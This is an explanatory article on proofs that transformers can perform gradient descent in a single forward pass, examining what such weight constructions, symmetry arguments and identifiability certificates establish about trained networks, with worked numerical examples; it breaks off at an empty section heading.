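# What Proofs That Transformers Can Run Optimization in a Forward Pass Establish About Trained Networks

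## What does a weight construction show?

A weight construction is an explicit setting of a neural network's weights, written by hand, that makes the network perform a stated computation. Since 2022, several research groups have published weight constructions for the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. They started from in-context learning, where a language model often does better at a task when its input contains a few solved examples, although its weights stay the same. Researchers did not know what computation produces this improvement. Gradient descent is now a candidate, because the constructions prove that a transformer can perform it on the examples in its input during one forward pass (a single run of the input through the network). Gradient descent normally sets a network's weights in training, but in the constructed transformer it operates on the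 activations, the intermediate values that the network computes from its input. This is called in-forward-pass optimization.

The result matters to AI safety because of the concept of a mesa-optimizer, which comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) gave a particularly simple construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They concluded from it, and from experiments on small networks, that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers". The construction alone could not support that conclusion, because its weights were written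 by people rather than produced by training.

### Attention with and without the softmax

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors called tokens. In a language model, each token stands for a word or part of a word, but in the constructions it holds numbers from a small regression problem.

Tokens exchange information in attention layers. The layer multiplies each token $e_i$ by three weight matrices to get a key $k_i = W_K e_i$, a query $q_i = W_Q e_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V e_i$. To update token $j$, it takes the dot product of the query $q_j$ with every key. These dot products are scores that determine how heavily each value $v_i$ counts in the update. A standard layer applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. It then sums the values with those numbers as coefficients, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix, the projection $P$, and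 adds the result to the token. Practical transformers run several of these computations in parallel, as separate "heads", and alternate attention layers with small feed-forward networks.

Linear self-attention leaves out the softmax, so that the raw scores serve as coefficients:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_j).$$

In linear attention, a coefficient can be negative or larger than one. Each term of the sum multiplies a value, a key and a query, all linear in the tokens, so the output is a polynomial of degree three in the input. Much of the theory uses linear attention because one can compare this polynomial term by term with the formula for a gradient step.

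### Least squares and one gradient step

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, define in-context learning using prompts that list inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with labels $y_i = h(x_i)$, for some unknown function $h$, and end with an unlabeled query input. The model has to predict the missing label. It learns a class of functions in context if, for functions drawn from that class, its error becomes small once the prompt is long enough. They remark that an ordinary least-squares routine also meets this definition. A transformer differs in that its learning routine can itself be the product of training on many prompts.

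Suppose that the unknown function is linear, $y = Wx$. Least squares looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises the average squared error on the examples,

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2 .$$

Gradient descent starts from some initial guess $W_0$ and moves a short distance in the direction in which $L$ falls fastest. With learning rate $\eta$, which sets the length of the move, one step changes the weight by

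$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top .$$

Each example contributes its prediction error times its input. For a query $x$, the prediction moves from $W_0x$ to $(W_0+\Delta W)x$.

The literature uses the word "weights" for two different things. The regression weight $W$ belongs to the problem in the prompt and differs from prompt to prompt, while the matrices $W_K$, $W_Q$, $W_V$ and $P$ belong to the transformer and stay fixed during the forward pass. There are also two losses. $L(W)$ measures how well $W$ fits the examples in one prompt, whereas the transformer's training loss is its squared error on the query, averaged over many prompts with different regression problems.

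### The construction of von Oswald and colleagues

Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues states that a single linear self-attention layer with one head can change every token exactly as one gradient step on $L$ would. Each token holds an input and its label together, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$. The matrices are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\,I,$$

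where $I$ is an identity matrix of the appropriate size. The key and query matrices keep the input $x$ and erase the label, so the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is simply $x_i^\top x_j$. The value matrix turns $(x_i, y_i)$ into $(0,\; W_0x_i - y_i)$, which is the prediction error of the initial guess on example $i$. The projection multiplies by the learning rate and divides by the number of examples. The input part of every value is zero, so only the label part of token $j$ can change, and the three matrices together change it to

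$$y_j + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i - y_i)\,(x_i^\top x_j) \;=\; y_j - \Delta W x_j .$$

The sum contains the same errors and inputs as the formula for $\Delta W$, so the layer leaves the input part of each token unchanged and subtracts $\Delta W x_j$ from the label part.

The construction carries out a learning step by changing the labels, because an attention layer can change tokens but cannot store a new $W$. This gives the same errors as updating the weight. The error on an example after a weight update, $(W_0+\Delta W)x_i - y_i$, equals $W_0x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)$, which is the error from keeping $W_0$ and subtracting $\Delta W x_i$ from the label.

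The query token's label is unknown, so the construction starts the token as $(x, -W_0x)$. The layer subtracts $\Delta W x$ and leaves $-(W_0+\Delta W)x$ in the label position, which is the updated prediction with the wrong sign. A transformer's final projection matrix can correct the sign by multiplying by $-1$ at read-out. Only the $N$ examples supply keys and values in the construction, so the query token receives the update without contributing to it.

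Take a case with single numbers in place of vectors. The prompt contains the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$ and the query $x = 3$; the initial guess is $W_0 = 0$ and the learning rate is $\eta = 0.1$. Ordinary gradient descent finds errors of $0 - 2 = -2$ and $0 - 3 = -3$, so

$$\Delta W = -\frac{0.1}{2}\big[(-2)\cdot 1 + (-3)\cdot 2\big] = 0.05\cdot 8 = 0.4 .$$

The weight after one step is 0.4 and the prediction for the query is $0.4 \cdot 3 = 1.2$.

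The attention layer arrives at the same number without ever writing down 0.4. The query token is $(3, 0)$, and the non-zero parts of the keys, values and scores are these:

| Example | Key | Value | Score against the query | Value × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | −2 | 1 · 3 = 3 | −6 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | −3 | 2 · 3 = 6 | −18 |

The last column adds up to −24. The projection multiplies this by $0.1/2 = 0.05$ and adds the result, −1.2, to the zero in the label position. After the sign flip, the prediction is 1.2.

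One step does not reach the least-squares weight for these two examples, which is $8/5 = 1.6$ and would give a prediction of 4.8. A second layer with the same matrices brings the prediction closer. The first layer has changed the examples to $(1, 1.6)$ and $(2, 2.2)$, so the second computes a further weight change of $0.05\,(1.6\cdot 1 + 2.2\cdot 2) = 0.3$. The prediction rises to $0.7\cdot 3 = 2.1$, exactly as it would after a second step of gradient descent. Stacked layers thus correspond to successive steps. Akyürek and colleagues published a different construction at about the same time, in which one step takes several layers.

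### Expressivity, learnability and identifiability

Proposition 1 is a result about expressivity, meaning what an architecture can compute for some setting of its weights. It shows that attention can implement gradient descent. It may be more useful as a guide to which matrices an experimenter should look for inside a trained layer.

A computation is learnable if a given training procedure, on given data, finds weights that perform it. Papers on constructions usually do not establish this. According to *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024), the work showing that transformers can implement gradient descent addresses only what they can represent, not whether training learns the constructed weights.

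The gap between what transformers can represent and what they learn can be wide. The standard example is parity, the function that determines whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, summarise evidence that transformers with layer normalisation (a routine rescaling of the activations) can represent parity but in practice fail to learn it. They explain this failure in terms of sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the output for a given string. Every flip changes parity, so a string of $N$ bits always has sensitivity $N$. Their main theorem shows that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many strings of low sensitivity once the inputs are long enough. Weights that compute parity at every length therefore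 occupy zero volume in the space of all weights.

Occupying zero volume does not by itself mean that training can't find a set of weights. The exact matrices of Proposition 1, with all their zeros, also occupy zero volume, but a small error in them causes only a small error in the prediction for a given prompt. In contrast, almost every small change to a set of parity weights makes the answer wrong on some sufficiently long string. A theorem about random weights does not establish what training will produce, but in experiments the bias towards low sensitivity persisted in the trained networks. The same experiments found that transformers reliably learn majority (whether a string has more ones than zeros), a function with exponentially many strings of zero sensitivity.

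Composition, where the output of one function becomes the input of the next, follows the same pattern as parity. Transformers can express it easily, but gradient methods repeatedly have trouble learning it in experiments collected in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025). Theory does not yet fully explain these experiments, because most hardness proofs show only that the hardest function in a class is hard to learn, and that may not be the function of interest. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) gives another reason for caution about constructions, which can be mathematically sound and still use something that the networks of interest lack. A well-known construction for parity, by Chiang and Cholak, gives each position $i$ its location as the fraction $i/n$ of the total length $n$. In language models with causal masking, where a token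 has access only to the tokens before it, the input length is not available at most positions.

Impossibility results apply more directly to trained networks than constructions do. If no weight setting of an architecture performs a computation, then no trained network of that architecture performs it, whatever the data. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, report a limit of roughly this kind. A one-layer linear transformer that has to recover the regression weight directly can perform only one step of gradient descent, but the same layer can perform many steps if it may write out intermediate results and read them back in.

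A function or algorithm is identifiable if the available evidence, such as training data, behaviour or weights, fixes it and excludes the others. In the example above the layer's output was 1.2. A layer that ignores the examples and multiplies every query by 0.4 would also have produced 1.2, though a second prompt with different labels would distinguish the two. Further prompts do not help when two descriptions fit the same formula. With $W_0 = 0$ the constructed layer's prediction is $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x)$, which is both a gradient step and a sum of the labels weighted by how similar each example is to the query. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested whether a fixed behaviour has a unique explanation under the criteria of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover algorithms from the insides of networks. In its experiments, several circuits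 reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms passed the tests for matching the same network.

### Five kinds of claim

The sentence "transformers do gradient descent in context" can express at least five claims, which need different evidence.

- (a) An identity holds for every weight setting. Linear attention always amounts to building a matrix $\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ from the prompt and applying it to the query vector, whatever the weights.
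- (b) Some weight setting performs the computation, as Proposition 1 proves for one gradient step.
- (c) The weights that minimise the training loss perform it, as Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved for one linear layer and a variant of gradient descent.
- (d) Training reaches weights that perform it, as Zhang and colleagues proved for one linear layer, a particular kind of starting point and an idealised training procedure with infinitely small steps.
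- (e) This particular network performs it, as von Oswald and colleagues argued for a trained layer whose weights matched their construction after rescaling.

An identity is the weakest of these for this purpose, because it does not distinguish one network from another. In the worked example, the layer builds a matrix that is the single number $0.05\,[(-2)\cdot 1+(-3)\cdot 2] = -0.4$ and applies it to the query 3 to get −1.2, which resembles applying a learned weight. A layer with random numbers in $W_V$ also builds a matrix from the prompt and applies it to the query, but its predictions are worthless.

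#### Existence and the lowest loss

Weights that perform a gradient step are not necessarily the weights with the lowest training loss. If the sign of $P$ in Proposition 1 is reversed, the layer performs a step of gradient ascent, and the proof that such weights exist is just as valid. On the two examples, ascent moves the regression weight to −0.4 and raises the loss $L$ from 3.25 to 5.05, while descent lowers it to 1.85. Expressivity alone therefore gives no reason to favor descent over ascent, or one learning rate over another. Both $\eta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.4$ yield valid constructions, though on this prompt the larger rate reaches the least-squares weight in one step.

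Even with the best learning rate, one plain gradient step may not recover the true weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that, with many examples, a plain step from zero multiplies each component of the true weight by the learning rate and by the variance of the corresponding input. Suppose the inputs have two independent components with variances 4 and 1. A rate of 1/4 gets the first component right but leaves the second at a quarter of its true size, while a rate of 1 gets the second right but makes the first four times too large. A layer that rescales each direction separately does better than any plain step. The minimum found by Ahn and colleagues does this, using a method called preconditioned gradient descent. The loss-minimising weights agree with Proposition 1, up to scaling, only when the inputs vary equally in all directions.

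#### The lowest loss and the end of training

Knowing which weights minimise the training loss does not tell us whether training will reach them. For example, gradient descent never changes the linear layer's weights if all its matrices start at zero. The layer's prediction is a product of two factors, one formed from the value and projection matrices and the other from the key and query matrices. The gradient with respect to each factor contains the other factor, so both gradients are zero, and the layer keeps predicting zero for every query although far better weights exist. Zhang and colleagues exclude this starting point by assumption in their convergence theorem and leave other random initialisation schemes to future work.

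Parity is harder to dismiss than the example of training from exact zeros, which nobody would do in practice. No weights can be more accurate than those that compute parity correctly, yet ordinary training from ordinary random starts doesn't find them.

A regression experiment comes closer to the constructions. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on noisy linear regression with eight-dimensional inputs and up to 16 examples per prompt. The regression weights came from a finite list of $M$ tasks, fixed before training. One can calculate the best possible predictor for such data by averaging the tasks on the list, weighting each by how well it fits the examples in the prompt. With more than about 64 tasks, the networks stopped matching this predictor. Their training loss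 stayed above the minimum that the predictor achieves, but they did much better than it on tasks outside the list.

Training stopped short of the best possible prediction here, but this does not show that the training procedure was the cause, because the minimum is over all predictors and the network may have had no weights that reach it. Raventós and colleagues found that larger networks stay with the listed tasks up to a higher $M$, which suggests that capacity plays a part. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two separate thresholds in a related setting, where a two-layer transformer predicts sequences from a fixed set of $K$ Markov chains (random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one). They attribute the lower threshold to a race during training between parts of the network that generalise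 and parts that memorise, and the upper one to a limit on how many chains the network can encode. If they are right, the lower threshold reflects learnability and the upper one expressivity, although both appear in the same plot as a change in the trained network's behaviour.

#### One training setup and another network

A proof or experiment that covers one training setup does not extend to a network trained differently. Raventós and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied the number of training tasks. With few tasks, the trained network behaved like a predictor that averages over the list of training tasks. With many, it behaved like ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights and does not use the list. For their main model, the switch came between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks. Below it, more training data brought the network closer to the averaging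 predictor, and above it, closer to ridge regression.

The earlier prompt shows how much this matters for a single prediction. If the list has only two tasks, $w = 1$ and $w = 2$, and the noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiments, the averaging predictor gives $w = 2$ a weight of about 0.88 because it fits the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$ better. The resulting regression weight is 1.88, and the prediction for the query is 5.64. Ridge regression with the matching penalty computes $8/(5+0.25) = 1.52$ and predicts 4.57. The gradient step of Proposition 1 gave 1.2. All three methods are reasonable, and knowing that a network is a transformer trained on linear regression would not tell an observer which prediction to expect.

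Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, observed a similar switch when they varied how different the training tasks were from one another. Earlier work had varied the number of tasks. The duration of training matters too. Gibson and colleagues distinguish four phases, according to whether their transformer memorised or generalised and whether it used the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs. The phases a training run went through, and their order, depended on $K$. For intermediate values of $K$, the network first learned to predict unfamiliar chains and later lost the ability as it memorised the chains in its training set. Whether a claim about "the trained network" is true can therefore depend on the checkpoint.

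Language models are even further from the theorems' setting. They learn from text that isn't arranged into pairs of inputs and labels, and their attention layers keep the softmax. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) reports that the weight matrices of real pretrained models have a much smaller share of near-zero entries than the hand-written constructions assume. This comparison is only suggestive, because a change of coordinates can turn a sparse matrix into a dense one without changing what the network computes.

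## How many weight settings perform the same computation?

Infinitely many weight settings produce the same layer as the matrices in Proposition 1. A trained network can therefore perform the constructed computation with weights that look nothing like those matrices, and comparing them entry by entry may miss the match. Most of these differences in weights are harmless because the outputs agree on every possible input. But when two weight settings agree on the training data and disagree on other inputs, the construction may describe only one of them.

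### Changes that cancel out

Two matrices are enough to describe a linear attention layer. With $A = W_K^\top W_Q$ and $B = PW_V$, the layer computes

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + B\Big(\sum_{i} e_i e_i^\top\Big) A\, e_j .$$

The four original matrices enter only through these two products, as von Oswald and colleagues remark about their own construction. One can therefore insert any invertible matrix $S$ between keys and queries. Replacing $W_Q$ by $SW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $S^{-\top}W_K$ has no effect, because

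$$(S^{-\top}W_K)^\top (SW_Q) = W_K^\top S^{-1}S\,W_Q = W_K^\top W_Q .$$

The same replacement works between $W_V$ and $P$.

In the earlier example, with examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$ and the query $x=3$, both $W_K$ and $W_Q$ were the matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Choosing $S = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ turns them into

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

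The first example's key is now $(1,-1)$ and the query is $(6,3)$. Their dot product is $6-3=3$, the same score as before. The second key, $(2,-2)$, again scores 6.

*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) counts how many parameters are redundant in this way. If a head's keys and queries have $D$ components, $S$ has $D^2$ entries, so the key and query weights can change in $D^2$ independent ways without affecting the head's output. The value and projection weights can change in another $D^2$ ways. In a standard layer with $H$ heads, a fraction $1/(2H)$ of the attention weights is therefore redundant. For example, a layer with 12 heads and token vectors of length 768 has about 2.36 million attention weights, of which 98,304 are redundant.

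In linear attention, multiplying $A$ by a number $s$ and dividing $B$ by $s$ also leaves the output unchanged. With $s=2$, the scores in the example double to 6 and 12, the value side halves, and the query's label still changes by −1.2. One therefore cannot read a trained layer's learning rate off $P$ alone, although Proposition 1 puts it there.

Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, prove that rescaling is the only freedom left in $A$ and $B$ for almost all weights of a single linear head. Their theorem has an exception when both matrices have rank 1, meaning that all the outputs of each matrix lie along a single line. The worked example falls under this exception. In it, the keys carry the inputs and the values carry the labels, but one can exchange the two roles:

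$$A' = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B' = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-0.05&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now the scores are label times query, $2\cdot 3 = 6$ and $3\cdot 3 = 9$, and the values contain the inputs 1 and 2. The change in the query's label is again $-0.05\,(1\cdot 6 + 2\cdot 9) = -1.2$. An experimenter who looked for inputs in the keys would find labels instead, even though the layer computes exactly the same function. The exchange is possible only because the example's inputs are single numbers. With inputs of two or more dimensions, $A$ has a higher rank, and only the rescaling is still possible.

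### Rotating the token vectors

The basis of the token vectors is also arbitrary if neighbouring weights can compensate. Suppose the weights before the attention layer produce $Re_i$ instead of $e_i$, where $R$ is a rotation. Replacing $A$ with $RAR^\top$ and $B$ with $RBR^\top$ makes the layer perform the same computation in the new coordinates, and a read-out that applies $R^\top$ recovers the original result.

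Rotation can destroy every zero in a matrix. The $A$ of the worked example is $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$, and a rotation by 45 degrees gives

$$R\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}R^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/2\\1/2&1/2\end{pmatrix},\qquad R = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Three of the four entries were zero before the change of coordinates, and now none is. The rank is still 1, and the eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix scales the vectors it maps to multiples of themselves) are still 1 and 0. A change of coordinates can alter a matrix's sparsity but not its rank.

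Checking properties that rotation preserves is a better test than counting near-zero entries. For $d$-dimensional inputs with a single number as the label, the $A$ of Proposition 1 is symmetric, with $d$ equal eigenvalues and one zero eigenvalue, and $B$ has rank 1. Rotating the construction preserves these properties, and rescaling it changes the size of the equal eigenvalues but leaves them equal.

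In the small regression networks of von Oswald and colleagues, the basis is fixed. Tokens enter the layer directly as $(x,y)$ and the prediction comes out at a fixed position, so there are no neighbouring weights to undo a rotation. A language model learns its token vectors, so their basis is not fixed in advance. In the one-layer regression networks, once the trained weights were corrected for scale, averaging them with the constructed weights gave the same loss as either set alone. In the five-layer networks, averaging after the same correction raised the loss.

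### What the other components rule out

The softmax removes the freedom of scale. Scores of 3 and 6 give the two examples softmax coefficients of about 0.05 and 0.95, but doubling the scores gives 0.002 and 0.998, and no change in $B$ can undo that. Henry and colleagues prove that, with the softmax, almost every choice of $A$ and $B$ gives a single-head layer a function that no other choice gives. For several heads, *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) states a theorem that two layers compute the same function only if reordering heads and inserting invertible matrices can turn one into the other. The theorem requires that the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads share the same $A$, which holds for almost all weights. The softmax also introduces a small redundancy, because adding a constant to all scores doesn't change its output. A bias term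 in the keys therefore has no effect, as Morrow shows.

Rotary position encoding, which many current language models use to represent word order, restricts the matrix $S$ between keys and queries. It splits each key and query into pairs of components and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then contains a rotation between $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that depends on the distance between the tokens, and $S$ cancels only if it commutes with that rotation for every distance. Tran and colleagues prove that this leaves one rotation and one scaling for each pair. For a head with 64 components, the number of free parameters in $S$ drops from 4,096 to 64. The freedom between the values and the projection is unchanged. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which rotates weights to make them easier to store at low precision, uses the value rotations and skips the key–query ones because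 too few remain to be useful.

Far fewer weight changes preserve a feed-forward layer's computation. The layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a rotation that mixes neurons before the function cannot be undone after it. With the common GELU function, one can only reorder the neurons. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Individual neurons are therefore more meaningful than individual components of a key or a query, which any $S$ can mix.

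Normalisation and the addition step limit which changes to the token basis preserve the network's computation. Without normalisation, any invertible change of basis would preserve it. RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Only rotations are then allowed, because they preserve this number while stretching changes it. Each layer adds its result to the token, so the same rotation has to apply throughout the network. *ARO* (2026) shows that rotating all the matrices that read from or write to the token vectors together leaves the function unchanged. LayerNorm, an older form, also subtracts the mean of the entries, which depends on the coordinates. For example, $(3,1)$ has mean 2, but flipping the sign of its second entry gives $(3,-1)$, with mean 1. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) finds that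 sign flips of single coordinates are compatible with RMSNorm but in general not with LayerNorm.

The symmetries of a whole transformer depend partly on what is held fixed. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) gives a symmetry group for all of a language model's weights that only allows the coordinates of the token vectors to be reordered. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) allow every rotation of these vectors, even with LayerNorm, because they first rewrite it as RMSNorm and merge the mean subtraction and learned scales into neighbouring matrices. Both sets of symmetries may be incomplete. According to Tran and colleagues, no existing work fully characterises the symmetries across the layers of deep models. Henry and colleagues characterise them for stacks of linear attention layers, under a condition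 on the layer widths, but those stacks have no feed-forward layers and no addition step.

It is also unclear how much of the difference between two trained networks is due to symmetry. One test is to align two independently trained networks using the known symmetries, then interpolate between their weights and check whether the loss rises along the way. Theus and colleagues found little or no rise for image transformers and GPT-2 models. Tran and colleagues found none on small datasets when they retrained entire models, but on ImageNet and large text datasets such as WikiText-103, the loss still rose whichever ordering of heads they tried. The larger networks may differ by more than symmetry, or the alignment method may have missed the right transformation. Tran and colleagues say there is generally no way to certify that an alignment is the best one.

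### Equal on the training data, different elsewhere

Training compares outputs only on the training data, and this can leave weights undetermined that do affect other inputs.

Suppose that the regression inputs have two coordinates and the second is zero in every training prompt. Tokens have the form $(x_1, x_2, y)$, and the layer has

$$A = \mathrm{diag}(1, c, 0),\qquad B = \mathrm{diag}(0, 0, -0.05).$$

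The number $c$ only ever multiplies zeros in training, so every value of $c$ gives the same predictions and the same training loss. Now take a new prompt that uses the second coordinate: the inputs are $(0,1)$ and $(0,2)$ with labels 2 and 3, and the query is $(0,3)$. The prediction is

$$0.05\,c\,(2\cdot 1\cdot 3 + 3\cdot 2\cdot 3) = 1.2\,c .$$

With $c=1$ the layer performs gradient descent and predicts 1.2. With $c=0$ it ignores the new coordinate, and with $c=-1$ it performs gradient *ascent* along that coordinate and predicts −1.2. All three layers fit the training data equally well, but only the first matches Proposition 1 on the new prompt.

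The training data does not determine which of these settings the network ends up with. The gradient with respect to the key and query weights on the second coordinate is always zero, so plain gradient descent leaves those weights at their random starting values. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights a little at each step, would push $c$ towards zero, and the layer would then ignore the coordinate.

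This situation occurs in practice. Von Oswald and colleagues trained with query tokens of the form $(x, 0)$, so in their single-layer networks the query weights on the label position had no influence on the loss. These weights do affect the output if the layer is applied a second time, because the query's label is then no longer zero. When von Oswald and colleagues applied their trained layer repeatedly with a damped step size, the loss fell just as it did under repeated gradient descent, which suggests that the undetermined weights were small. The training data cannot have made them small, so they probably started out small.

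### When the data determine the function

Yau and colleagues found a condition under which this kind of ambiguity cannot occur, in *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024). They study one layer of linear attention with $H$ heads and look at its output for the last token. If $Z$ is the matrix whose columns are the tokens and $z_n$ is the last column, the output is

$$\hat y = \sum_{h=1}^{H} B_h Z\,(Z^\top A_h z_n),$$

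where $A_h$ and $B_h$ are the two products for head $h$. Written out, coordinate $a$ of the output is

$$\hat y_a = \sum_{j,k,\ell}\Big(\sum_h (B_h)_{aj}(A_h)_{k\ell}\Big)\;\langle z_{j}, z_{k}\rangle\, z_{\ell n},$$

where $z_j$ is row $j$ of $Z$, the list of values that coordinate $j$ takes across the tokens. The inner bracket contains only weights and the rest contains only data. The layer is therefore an ordinary linear predictor, applied to features that are cubic in the input.

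In the worked example, the rows are $x = (1,2,3)$ and $y = (2,3,0)$, counting the query as the last token. The feature $\langle x,y\rangle$ times the query's input is $8\cdot 3 = 24$. Its coefficient is −0.05 and every other coefficient is zero, so the attention layer changes the query's label by −1.2. The version with labels in the keys has the same coefficient, since $\langle x,y\rangle$ and $\langle y,x\rangle$ are the same feature. Yau and colleagues prove that, in general, two layers compute the same function exactly when their coefficients agree after combining the two orders of each pair.

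#### Learning the layer by regression

The coefficients of a linear attention layer with $H$ heads form a $d^2\times d^2$ matrix of rank at most $H$, where $d$ is the length of a token. Yau and colleagues drop the rank limit, which leaves a linear predictor that they can fit by least squares. They then use a singular value decomposition to split the fitted matrix into at most $d^2$ rank-1 matrices, each of which becomes one head of an attention layer. The method runs in polynomial time, and the number of examples it needs to get within $\varepsilon$ of the error of the best linear attention layer with any number of heads grows as $d^4/\varepsilon$, even if the data don't come from an attention layer.

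This learnability result applies to their regression algorithm. It does not show that gradient descent on the attention weights succeeds, which they tested experimentally. They generated data from a random single-head layer and trained larger networks on these data with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. Extra heads helped, and for $d=2$ and $d=4$, networks with $d^2$ heads came close to the regression algorithm's error. Extra layers gave diminishing returns and sometimes made the results worse. A full transformer layer, with softmax and a feed-forward network, was not significantly better than a single linear layer.

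#### The certificate

The same features give a test for identifiability. Let $\phi(Z)$ be the vector of features, with each pair $\{j,k\}$ counted once, and let $\Lambda$ be the average of $\phi(Z)\phi(Z)^\top$ over the training data. If the smallest eigenvalue of $\Lambda$ is positive, all layers that minimise the training loss compute the same function on all inputs, including those unlike the training data.

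The proof is short when some layer fits the data exactly. Every minimiser then fits them exactly, so two minimisers with coefficients $c$ and $c'$ satisfy $(c-c')^\top\phi(Z)=0$ for each training input. Squaring and averaging gives

$$(c-c')^\top\Lambda\,(c-c') = 0 .$$

The left side is at least the smallest eigenvalue times $\lVert c-c'\rVert^2$, so $c=c'$.

This test can extend a result about a hand-written layer to trained ones. If the hand-written layer fits the data exactly and the data pass the test, then any layer of this type with the lowest possible training loss computes the same function, however it was found. Yau and colleagues apply this to a construction that simulates Turing machines of bounded size, step by step. On data that pass the test, their algorithm learns a layer that runs every machine and input within the bounds, including those absent from training.

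The exact-fit condition can be dropped if the layer has at least $d^2$ heads. Training also has to reach the minimum or come close to it. For approximate minimisers, Yau and colleagues give a bound on the disagreement that loosens as the smallest eigenvalue shrinks and as the input grows. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so data that fail it may still determine the function. Independent random entries pass if their fourth moment exceeds the square of their second moment. Entries that are always 1 or −1 don't meet this condition. For them, $\langle z_j,z_j\rangle$ is the same for every coordinate, so the data cannot separate the corresponding features.

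The regression prompts of von Oswald and colleagues fail the test. With one-dimensional inputs there are six features: $\langle x,x\rangle$, $\langle x,y\rangle$ and $\langle y,y\rangle$, each multiplied by either the query's input or its label. The query's label is always zero, so three features vanish and $\Lambda$ has zero eigenvalues. A single linear layer also cannot fit the data exactly, because one gradient step does not solve the regression problem. With four or more heads, the same argument applies to the other three features, which are linearly independent when the regression weight varies enough. That determines the layer's prediction for every prompt whose query label is zero, but not for other prompts.

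#### The test with stochastic gradient descent

Yau and colleagues tried the certificate on a memory task in which each token holds a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, and the correct output for a query $q$ is $\sum_j \langle q,k_j\rangle v_j$. Apart from sign and learning rate, this output is the gradient step of Proposition 1 with $W_0=0$, inputs $k_j$, and labels $v_j$. Unlike von Oswald and colleagues, they filled the query's empty value position with random noise, so the features that involve it did not vanish.

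They used keys and values of dimension 4 and $2^{14}$ training examples. In one dataset the keys and values were Gaussian, and the smallest eigenvalue was 0.06. In the other, the keys were perpendicular vectors of length 1, and so were the values. This makes some features identical, because for three different key coordinates the feature is the product $q_jq_kq_\ell$ whichever of the three is labeled $\ell$. The smallest eigenvalue was therefore zero.

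Yau and colleagues trained layers with 1, 2, 4 and 8 heads by SGD, three times each, and compared the learned coefficients with the true ones. On the Gaussian data the error was effectively zero. On the perpendicular data the learned coefficients were far from the true ones, so those layers computed a different function from the one that generated their training data. The regression algorithm's accuracy also depended on the data. When Yau and colleagues mixed the two datasets, it came closer to the true function as the smallest eigenvalue increased.

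The theorem covers one layer of linear attention, and its proof does not carry over directly to a standard transformer. With softmax, the output is no longer linear in a fixed, finite set of coefficients. Stacking linear layers keeps the output polynomial, but the degree triples with each layer, from 3 to 9 to 27, and the number of possible features grows with it. Even for one layer, the certificate determines the function but not which algorithm computes it.

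## Does training find the constructed weights?

Experiments and theorems both indicate that training one linear attention layer on random linear regression problems finds the constructed weights, up to a rescaling that leaves the layer's output unchanged. There is less evidence for networks that have several layers, keep the softmax or learn to continue a sequence. Ordinary training has also failed to produce some computations that a transformer can perform.

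### One layer trained on regression prompts

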